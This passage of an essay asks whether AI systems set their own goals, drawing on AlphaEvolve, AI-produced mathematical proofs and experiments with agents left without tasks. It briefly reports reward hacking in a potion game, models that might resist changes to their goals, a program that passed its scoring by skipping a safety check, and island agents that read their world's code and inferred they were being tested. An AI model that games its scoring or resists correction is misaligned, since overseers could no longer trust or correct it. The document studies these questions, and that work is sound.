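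Altman imagined that in a few years a model called GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could tell the story of how it found the theory, which problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it …*. Altman asked Deutsch whether this would convince him that the model was a general intelligence. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

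Windows Central objects that such a model might still be poor at many other things, but breadth isn't what impressed Deutsch. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his statement about the test, in which he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

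Engineers build language models more or less by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Deutsch's essay said that programmers would have to give up that method, and his answer is consistent with this. He agreed only about what would count as evidence, and didn't say that more training of this kind would ever produce it.

The story would need checking, because a language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem even if it never chose one. People also invent reasons for what they did, and historians check their accounts against letters and notebooks. A similar check on GPT-8's account could use a record of the other problems it had considered and dropped, and of what people had told it to do. If an OpenAI employee had typed "please solve quantum gravity", that instruction would explain why GPT-8 worked on the problem.

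### Whether criticism needs a fixed standard

Deutsch says that people improve their objectives, and "improve" seems to imply a standard. A player who gives up a winning attack for a more interesting position must care about interesting positions. If she later decides they are overrated, she needs a reason for that too, and the regress Strawson described begins again.

So criticising an objective does require another standard, but this doesn't mean that one standard must stay fixed above the rest. For example, a man who values both honesty and kindness might hurt a friend with a blunt remark and decide that honesty doesn't require him to volunteer every opinion. A year later, he might realise that he has been lying to his daughter about her chances as a singer, and decide that kindness sometimes means telling people what they don't want to hear. Each value gives him a standard for criticising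 his idea of the other.

The stamp collector can't do this, because it has only one standard. Dennis's imaginary system, which makes paper clips until the world has enough of them, can criticise its lower goals but not its highest. A defender of goal preservation may say that the man also has a single utility function, in which honesty and kindness have different weights. But this function is of Armstrong's second kind, which only describes his preferences, so it has to change when he does, and nothing in him works to keep it the same.

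Deutsch's account is therefore coherent, but it is less distinctive of people than he suggests. It requires an agent that has several standards and can revise each in light of the others. He gives no method for building such an agent, though nothing in the description rules out a machine.

He does propose another sign of a thinking program, which is that without running it, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. This can't be enough by itself, because a program that prints random letters might eventually print any sentence but has no objectives to revise.

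### Whether training fixes a language model's goal

Deutsch's chess engine has its goal written into its code. An engineer can find the rule that defines a win, reverse it, and get a program that tries to lose. A language model has no such rule. The finished model contains no instruction to pursue its training score, and, as Levine warned about reward functions, the score alone doesn't show what the model aims at.

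The argument for goal preservation is therefore harder to apply to language models than to the stamp collector. A model that has no explicit utility function may still resist changes to its behaviour, but researchers would have to run experiments to find out.

A language model also doesn't have the chess engine's limitation, because its designers have not ruled out the alternatives Deutsch mentions. It can describe all of them, including throwing the game or inventing a new one, and it can try any of them if someone asks. Deutsch's objection still applies to the model's need to be asked.

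Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. A chess engine passes easily, since it plays for checkmate from any position. A language model may produce a sonnet, a tax calculation or a deliberately lost game, depending on the request, but in each case it does roughly what someone asked, in a way that its training favoured. One can state this goal in advance, and it rules out a good deal, such as answering a question about tax with a sonnet. So when a model changes task because its user does, a deeper goal explains the change, as it did when the architect switched to a single storey because the lift proved too expensive.

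The model can criticise that deeper goal in words, perhaps quite well, but its connections normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. If it concludes on Monday that obeying users is a poor aim, that conclusion won't affect what it does on Tuesday unless something preserves it, such as a stored note or further training. A person's conclusions can also fade within a day, but some last for decades.

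A lasting change that nobody asked for would be better evidence that a model had revised its goal. Suppose a model instructed only to win at chess began giving up won games for more interesting positions, and continued after its trainers penalised it for losing. People would call this a style in a club player who did it for years, but an engineer would probably report it as a fault in the model. One could test which description fits by asking the model what it finds interesting and checking whether its answer predicts the next game it gives up.

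## 2023 to 2026: machines that solve problems people chose

Since 2023, AI systems have solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Deutsch's quantum-gravity test also requires an account of why the machine chose its problem, and in the cases so far, the machines have mostly worked on problems because people asked them to.

### Proposing programs and scoring them

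FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, combine a language model with evolutionary search. The model doesn't answer a mathematical question directly. It writes computer programs, and the programs construct possible answers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, which is much like FunSearch's:

1. A person writes instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
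2. The system picks some earlier programs from its database and shows them to the language model.
3. The model proposes changes.
4. The system runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best of the programs that work go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The system also tries to keep the database varied. It might hold on to the best short program as well as the best long one, even if the short one scores lower.

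Suppose the problem is to put as many counters as possible on a four-by-four board with no three in a straight line. The evaluator gives zero if any three line up and otherwise counts the counters. The first program goes through the board row by row, placing a counter wherever it can without completing a line, and scores 6. The language model then generates a new program that tries the edge squares first, leaving out the corners. This program fills all eight of those squares and scores 8, the maximum, since each of the four rows can hold at most two counters. FunSearch's best-known result is for a related puzzle in eight dimensions, where it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

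*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for most of them and improved on it for several. The system suits problems in which someone wants to find an object with good numerical properties, but it is not a general-purpose solver.

The user normally supplies the evaluator. In the counters example, the evaluator contains the whole goal, and nothing the language model writes can change it. If the model proposed a different puzzle, such as finding the fewest counters that leave no room for another, its programs would get low scores.

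Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for, because they discovered some of their own constraints only when they saw its results. An engineer might ask for a faster program and receive one that is fast because it skips a safety check. She then adds a test for the check. This corrects an error in her evaluator, and her deeper goal explains the change, because she would have said she wanted the check if anyone had asked her beforehand. But some constraints may have formed only as the results came in, in which case asking beforehand would not have revealed them.

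AlphaEvolve fits the claim that creativity is error correction better than almost anything a person does. It generates attempts, scores them against a fixed standard and builds on the best. But its variation is not blind in the biologists' sense, because the model was trained on a great deal of existing code and is given earlier programs that did well. Kronfeldner found the same coupling between variation and selection in Kekulé's work on benzene.

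### Erdős's unit distances

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős found a better way to use a grid. A circle of radius 5 around a grid point passes through 12 others, because 25 equals 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². In a large grid, nearly every point therefore has 12 others at a distance of 5, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1. Some larger circles pass through even more points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n* to the power 1 + δ once *n* was large enough.

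In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed δ, the model's construction reaches *n* to the power 1 + δ for infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The model replaced the ordinary grid with points from more complicated number systems, called number fields, in which many more differences have length 1.

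Erdős had chosen the problem and offered $500 for an answer either way. OpenAI's staff put it in a collection of his problems that they were using to test the model. The model had to choose its own approach within that assignment. For example, it chose a subgoal when it wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" in its working.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Nine of them then published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model had produced the mathematics in one go, and people had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the explanation. Sawin found a simpler argument for one part of the proof.

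Mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how original it was. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Noga Alon called the construction elegant and clever, and pointed out that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Thomas Bloom was impressed too, but a little less so when he learned that the model had generalised Erdős's own construction. To find it, he wrote, a good mathematician would have had to do all of the following:

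- spend a lot of time on the conjecture
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős believed it
- expect other number fields to be worth exploring
- know the relevant theory well enough to see that it could finish the job

Many of the ingredients were already in the literature. The new idea was to use an endless series of ever more complicated number fields instead of a single one. By Simonton's formula, this idea would be highly creative if a person had it, since few people would have thought of it and fewer would have expected it to work.

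Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, suggested a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could complete it in time *t* with a hint of *k* bits, meaning the answers to *k* yes-or-no questions. Without it, she could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. A 3-bit hint has 8 possibilities, and a 30-bit hint has more than a billion.

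The hint "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, although Gowers would count it as more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that the whole hint for the unit-distance proof would be fairly short. He thinks the hint for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof of a related conjecture would be much longer, because that proof needed several surprising ideas. If he is right, a program with wide knowledge and the capacity for many attempts could find the unit-distance proof largely by trying things, as the burglar with the faulty safe does. People collectively had the knowledge, but most of them were trying to prove the conjecture.

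Gowers had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a machine finding without deep insight, but he didn't expect the relief to last.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a proof settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official version of the problem allows such a force.

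OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the work began after OpenAI staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new, much more capable internal model, so they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. They gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof that fluid flow stays smooth, and others the versions that require a proof that the smoothness can break down.

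Nearly 100 agents solved a version of one of the easier problems, about a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems and moved agents from the others to it. They also gathered the most useful findings from each group and used them to prompt the agents again. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the result 88 hours after the start.

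The staff therefore chose the problem twice, first when they drew up the list and again when they moved the agents. The second choice depended on what the agents had found, and an engineer could probably automate that kind of choice with a selector for learning progress, like those in autotelic agents. The first choice also owed a good deal to other people, since the staff took the problem from Clay's list and started that week because of a rumour.

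Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, calls the result by far the most important proof an AI model has produced, if it holds up. Its originality is harder to judge. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the work as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. According to the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Buckmaster credits the ideas behind their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied how outside forces can make a fluid break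 down. OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, though that doesn't establish how much its agents owed to the earlier work. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's work, including drafts they kept in Codex, and OpenAI denies it.

### What the computer checked

OpenAI released its proof as a 166-page paper and as a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours.

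The two versions don't match, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They explain the risk with a much simpler case. A user claims that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the user's proof wrongly rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, the original expression equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1. The user asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, but ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The code passed, so Lean had confirmed the claim even though the user's argument was wrong.

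In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the closest Lean version needs five because the two arguments add up different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

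As of December 2026, there is a computer-checked proof of the version with an outside force, and a written proof that mathematicians are still working through. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not awarded the prize. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but they had not yet released the data others need to check one of its main steps.

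The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

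This time the result was a proof rather than a counterexample, which removes some of the comfort Gowers had found in May. Nobody has read the whole proof, so nobody can yet say how long a hint it would have needed.

Even so, many mathematicians were unhappy with it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. People had this deeper goal before a machine produced the proof. In March, months before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao of UCLA gave an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A proof that taught nobody anything would not meet that goal. Alpöge's proof may still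 contain new ideas, and mathematicians are now looking for them.

The AI systems have done best where a computer or a careful reader can judge a finished attempt by a known standard. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but nobody has an evaluator that can predict whether people will learn from it.

### Who decides what to work on

OpenAI ended its May announcement by saying that people choose the problems that matter and decide which questions to pursue next. In September 2026, in a post called "Research acceleration", the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Both statements describe how one company divides the work, and neither gives a reason to think that a model couldn't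 set priorities if someone let it.

Anthropic's figures sound more dramatic. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. By "leads" it means that Claude works at a level Anthropic labels AL4, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if the figures are accurate, Claude can lead a piece of work without having chosen it.

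The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, goes further because it proposes its own research ideas, then writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper about them. In the terms used here, it invents goals, since nobody gives it a list of ideas to pick from. But those ideas serve the purpose its makers built it for, which is to produce papers on machine learning, and it can't choose to study a different field.

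A young academic who needs publications to keep her job may choose her topics in much the same way. But she might keep working on a topic after journals stopped accepting her papers on it, as the painter kept etching. A system built to produce papers would have no reason to do so.

Open-ended research is difficult for AI agents even when people provide the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly. Still, these agents had no evaluator to identify good answers, and they did much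 worse than the agents working on mathematics.

### Taste in questions

An agent that chose its own problems would need some way to tell which ones were worth solving. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, how interesting they found various problems. They also put similar questions to 12 language models from five families.

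Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers. If half the contestants rate a problem 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but no contestant's rating. The models also agreed only weakly with people's reasons for finding a problem interesting. Models that judged interest well didn't necessarily judge difficulty well. Mistral's models came closest to people on interest, while the other families did better on difficulty.

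Gemini's choices on Picbreeder lacked variety in much the same way. A research field may need people who disagree about what is interesting. If everyone had shared the common opinion of Erdős's conjecture, nobody would have looked for a counterexample.

The belief that humans will remain the judges of which questions are worth asking rests mainly on the lack of any way to check such judgments. A proof is either valid or invalid, but it may take decades to learn whether a question was worth asking. When Bloom assesses an AI's proof, he asks whether it has taught people something new about the problem. For the unit-distance proof, his answer was a qualified yes, because the proof showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected. No evaluator in 1946 could have worked that out from the question alone.

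People don't have such an evaluator either. They pick up their taste from teachers, from colleagues and from seeing which problems proved fruitful, and all of this leaves records that a model can learn from. Erdős even put prices on his problems, offering $300 for this one in 1982 and $500 by 1995. Simon would have said that finding a good problem is one more problem to solve. Gowers, writing about mathematical ability in general, doubts that anyone will find something people can do that AI models in principle cannot. He thinks any advantage people still have is almost certainly that they do some things more efficiently.

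These critics are right that the evidence doesn't show that taste will always be uniquely human. But a model that learned from Erdős's prices would learn to predict what Erdős found interesting, which is different from having taste of its own. A student also often starts by working on what her supervisor likes, but over the years she may come to find some of it tedious and to care about a question he thinks is a waste of time. The studies so far have compared models' judgements with people's at a single moment, so they couldn't have detected a similar change in a model.

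Choosing a problem also doesn't require having thought of it. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI and released an unfinished proof on the same day as Alpöge. Riemann posed the problem long before Masullo was born, but nobody made Masullo work on it. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for at most 88 hours, and some had been working on other Millennium problems until staff moved them. We can't tell from their record which problem, if any, they would have picked themselves.

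## 2025 to 2026: what AI agents do when given no task

OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes because staff told them to, so their work doesn't show what they would have chosen to do. Since 2025, several research groups have studied language-model agents with no assigned task. Some let an agent choose from a list of goals, and others left it alone with a few tools or put it in a simulated world. A language model produces nothing until it receives text, so even these experiments start with instructions, and the results depend partly on the wording.

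### Choosing a potion

Molinaro and colleagues gave people and models a potion game that allows an unusually precise comparison of how the two choose goals. To brew one of the six potions, a player must pick two or four ingredients from a set of four, in the right order. There are 12 possible sequences of two and 24 of four, so a blind guess succeeds about 8% of the time for a two-ingredient potion and 4% for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes give clues to others.

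Each player first practised every potion twice. On each of the next 144 turns, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and saw whether the flask filled. In a surprise test, players then attempted each potion four times without seeing the results. People got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes. Each of the five models played 50 times, in a text version that listed the model's earlier attempts.

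To measure how varied a player's choices were, Molinaro and colleagues calculated their entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₆ ln *p*₆)

Here *p*₁ is the share of turns on which the player chose the first potion, *p*₂ is the share for the second, and so on. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0. A player who splits her turns equally between two potions scores 0.69, and one who splits them equally among all six scores 1.79. The table gives averages. "Easy" potions are those with two ingredients.

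| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in test | Chose an easy potion | Chose the same potion again | Variety of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

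Once people knew the recipes, they tended to cycle through the potions, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. It filled far more flasks than people did, but its median test score was 17%, about the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 did much the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list and usually failed to brew it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people do and learned little.

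Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as people did, and it learned nearly every recipe. But almost all its runs ended with a perfect or near-perfect test score, while people's scores varied widely.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to think step by step, it stayed with the same potion even more often, on 98% of turns, so having its reasoning set to a minimum does not seem to explain its narrow choices. The same instruction raised Qwen3's variety score to 0.73, still far below people's, and Gemini's to 1.70. The researchers also told these three models to answer as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. That hardly changed GPT-5 or Qwen3, but made Gemini repeat itself less than people do.

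None of the five models is newer than 2025, and later ones may choose differently. Molinaro and colleagues tried one later model, GPT-5.4, on a website matching the one people had used. It tended to repeat both the potion and the ingredients, whether or not they had worked.

Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's strategy reward hacking because it exploited a known way of getting positive feedback. That seems harsh, since nobody had asked the players to learn all six recipes, and repeating a recipe that works is a good way to get full flasks. The human players' behavior is harder to explain, because most of them did more than the game asked. They may have been curious or bored, or, as students in a psychology experiment, they may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see them try things.

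A second game shows that sticking to a goal can be weak evidence of caring about it. The player scores points by filling nets with crab, octopus or fish. A net holds only one kind, so switching kinds empties it. People tend to persist with a half-full net after it would pay to switch. Gemini and Qwen3 had about the same bias as people, and GPT-5 had a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10.

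Claude therefore kept to its first choice even after that choice had stopped helping it score points. This is how the painter's etching passed the test for a new final goal, yet few people would conclude that Claude had come to value crab for its own sake. The painter would look for another way to etch if she lost her press, but nothing in the game suggests that Claude would look for another way to get crab. A better test would also check whether an agent finds new means when the old ones fail.

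### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more freedom. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island, and called the combination Eko. The island has flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no scoring system. Eko receives a written description of where everything is, and it can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. If it throws the rock hard enough, the impact creates more cubes.

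Thirteen copies of Eko each spent thirty hours alone on the island. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the assistant's conversation started over. Eko kept its own files, including a log of events and a file of things it had learned.

The copies started out identical but soon did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point. The first got there in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes and bowled the rock at a triangle of ten pins. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

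Cloos and colleagues looked for four features that scholars have found in the play of people and animals.

- Eko set itself unnecessary rules. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a monument and planned to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- It returned to old activities and varied them. Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, and checked a list of earlier ones so that it could pick a new shape.
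- It pretended. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand in as the hour hand.
- It pursued goals for their own sake and held them lightly. Agent 1 took a last walk through some scattered cubes because it knew that the island was about to reset.

The researchers asked another Claude model to find and score such episodes in the transcripts. Agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each feature as those running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the form of play and leave open whether Eko enjoys anything.

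Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It cancelled its record and tried again with a stricter standard. This is error correction toward a goal, and the agent seems to have set that goal itself, since nobody had asked it to juggle.

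Another episode fits that description less well. Agent 9 threw the ring into the sea while testing how far it could throw it, then built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. The heart was a new aim suggested by a failure, like the potter's bowl, rather than a correction of the bad throw. A deeper goal of doing something interesting would explain the heart no better than it explained the art student's grapes.

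### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four tasks they had not been preparing for, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to thirteen agents whose files were still blank.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
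| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar, but two managed only 4 blocks | Similar; every tower had more than 4 blocks |

The model had not changed, so the difference had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers erased every mention of a technique or belief from an agent's notes, then ran the agent five times on each task. Without the note that the rock makes cubes, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it should stack blocks by throwing them, and it built taller towers once that belief was erased. The researchers edited the notes of only three agents, but the results are good evidence that Eko learned things and did not just write about learning.

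These experiments tell us less about the agent's goals, because the researchers erased its techniques and beliefs, not its pursuits. Agent 12 shows why the difference matters. It recorded in its notes, as a verified fact, that jumping is useless for climbing, and advised against trying it. This was wrong, and the agent never stood on a hill. The mistake may partly explain why it spent 25 hours drawing, which looks like a personal taste. People also form tastes this way. A boy who decides after one bad season that he can't play football may take up chess and still be devoted to it at forty.

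The designers had made the island's rock produce cubes, for agents to discover. They didn't know that a cube thrown in mid-jump also picks up the speed of the jump. Six agents discovered this. A cube that agent 9 threw gently upwards from the ground reached a height of 8.8 units, and the same throw during a jump reached 25.6. If the cube was picking up the agent's speed, a throw while falling should go lower than a throw from the ground. The agent tried this, and the cube reached 8.1.

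OpenAI's Codex had added this rule when it wrote the island's program, although the designers had not asked for it in their description of the world. Eko therefore discovered a rule that no one on the team knew about, but that another AI system had written. Another time, an agent wrongly decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the island has no air.

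For one of the inexperienced agents, free exploration helped with an assigned goal. The researchers told it to build as many five-block towers as possible. It built two, said this was the maximum for twelve cubes, and went off to explore. While moving the rock around, it noticed a cube that hadn't been there before, and it began throwing the rock on purpose to make more. Once it could make more cubes, it returned to the assigned goal and brought the total to five towers.

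### How much the instructions explain

Cloos and colleagues had given Eko a file called SOUL.md that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. An agent that follows instructions will explore and keep changing activities because it was told to, so Eko's juggling and drawing would be subgoals of an assigned goal.

The researchers therefore ran five more Claude agents without the file. They also cut their opening instructions to little more than where to find the agent's workspace and the island's controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs is a small sample, and the list of activities came from watching earlier agents, so it might miss other differences. Still, the agents evidently found things to do without the description.

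The agents still received other encouragement. Whenever an agent ended its turn, an automatic message asked it not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted. Agent 9 once finished a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the edge, and answered several of these messages with a single full stop. The researchers also found that without the hourly restarts, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Agents were advised to label hypotheses in their knowledge file and note what would confirm or refute them, which is close to an invitation to experiment. These instructions asked for activity and learning but did not mention bowling or butterflies.

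Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 received the full description of a curious, easily bored Eko but took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the assistants and their built-in instructions may explain part of the difference.

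An earlier experiment also found large differences between models. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle after the first started from the agent's last message. The agents could only keep notes and send messages to an operator. Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but also described them as "designed for continuous exploration".

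In all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents worked on projects. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on the scent trails of ants, with a repellent scent to mark bad routes, then wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agents explored philosophical questions about their own nature. One Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own next action, and its prediction was wrong.

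Szeider set the models to produce fairly predictable text, which may have made repeated runs more alike. But Grok 4, whose randomness was set to zero, showed a different pattern in each of its three runs. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness.

An agent's surroundings presumably also affect what it does. Szeider's agents could work only on their own notes and thoughts, while a later Claude model that had cubes and hills spent its time building and climbing. In early trials, before Cloos and colleagues sealed the island off from the rest of the computer, some Eko agents read the code that defined their world. Some also worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

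Nachkov and colleagues got duller results from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, although they told it to be curious and propose its own tasks. It proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to how common such exercises are in the training data. If the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, it was liable to propose the same one again. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied, but it didn't record the request, so the effect didn't last.

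Agents can also get goals from one another. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation without a set objective, agents live on a grid, need food to survive, and can leave written notes that outlast them. Each agent has an assigned personality and can see how much energy and life it has left. In one run, agents posted orders for everyone to report to a command hub. Agents also wrote manifestos in response, urging everyone to pursue their own goals and collaborate freely. An agent that obeyed such a manifesto would be taking its goal from someone else, as people often do when they join a movement.

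### Adopted, copied or trained

Some agents in these experiments may have adopted goals of their own. They may also have been imitating what people have written about how someone with free time behaves. Or the training that turns a language model into an assistant may have given them a habit of keeping busy, so that they make up work when they have none. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same agent.

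The activities on the island look borrowed, since people write about hearts, sundials, basketball and the constellation Orion. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned facts about a world they had never seen. That is right about Eko's knowledge, but the goals could still be copies, just as a child can get the idea of bowling from television and still have to learn how to knock down pins with the ball she has.

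Removing familiar words is one way to test for imitation. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients in their game with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", the models' choices of goal changed little, so stories about alchemists don't explain those choices. A similar test on the island would be harder because the agents reason in English and would soon call any tall pile a tower.

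To find out how much comes from the later training, researchers could compare one model before and after it became an assistant. If only the assistant kept itself occupied, that would support the third reading. The earlier model might not be able to operate Eko's body, so they would need a simpler world. They could also send the agent a neutral message, such as the time of day, instead of one asking it not to stop. That would still set the model running, without suggesting that anyone wanted it to be active.

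Agent 12 would be a good subject for testing the first reading. The researchers could erase its false belief about jumping but keep its record of drawings. If it then climbed the hills and never drew again, it had probably drawn because it thought it could do little else. If it climbed for an hour and went back to drawing, that would look more like a preference. They could then hide the cubes and see whether it made pictures out of something else, or interrupt a drawing with an assigned task and see whether it returned to the drawing afterwards. Returning would be a better sign that it had adopted the goal than refusing the task, because people who love their hobbies also put them down when someone needs help.

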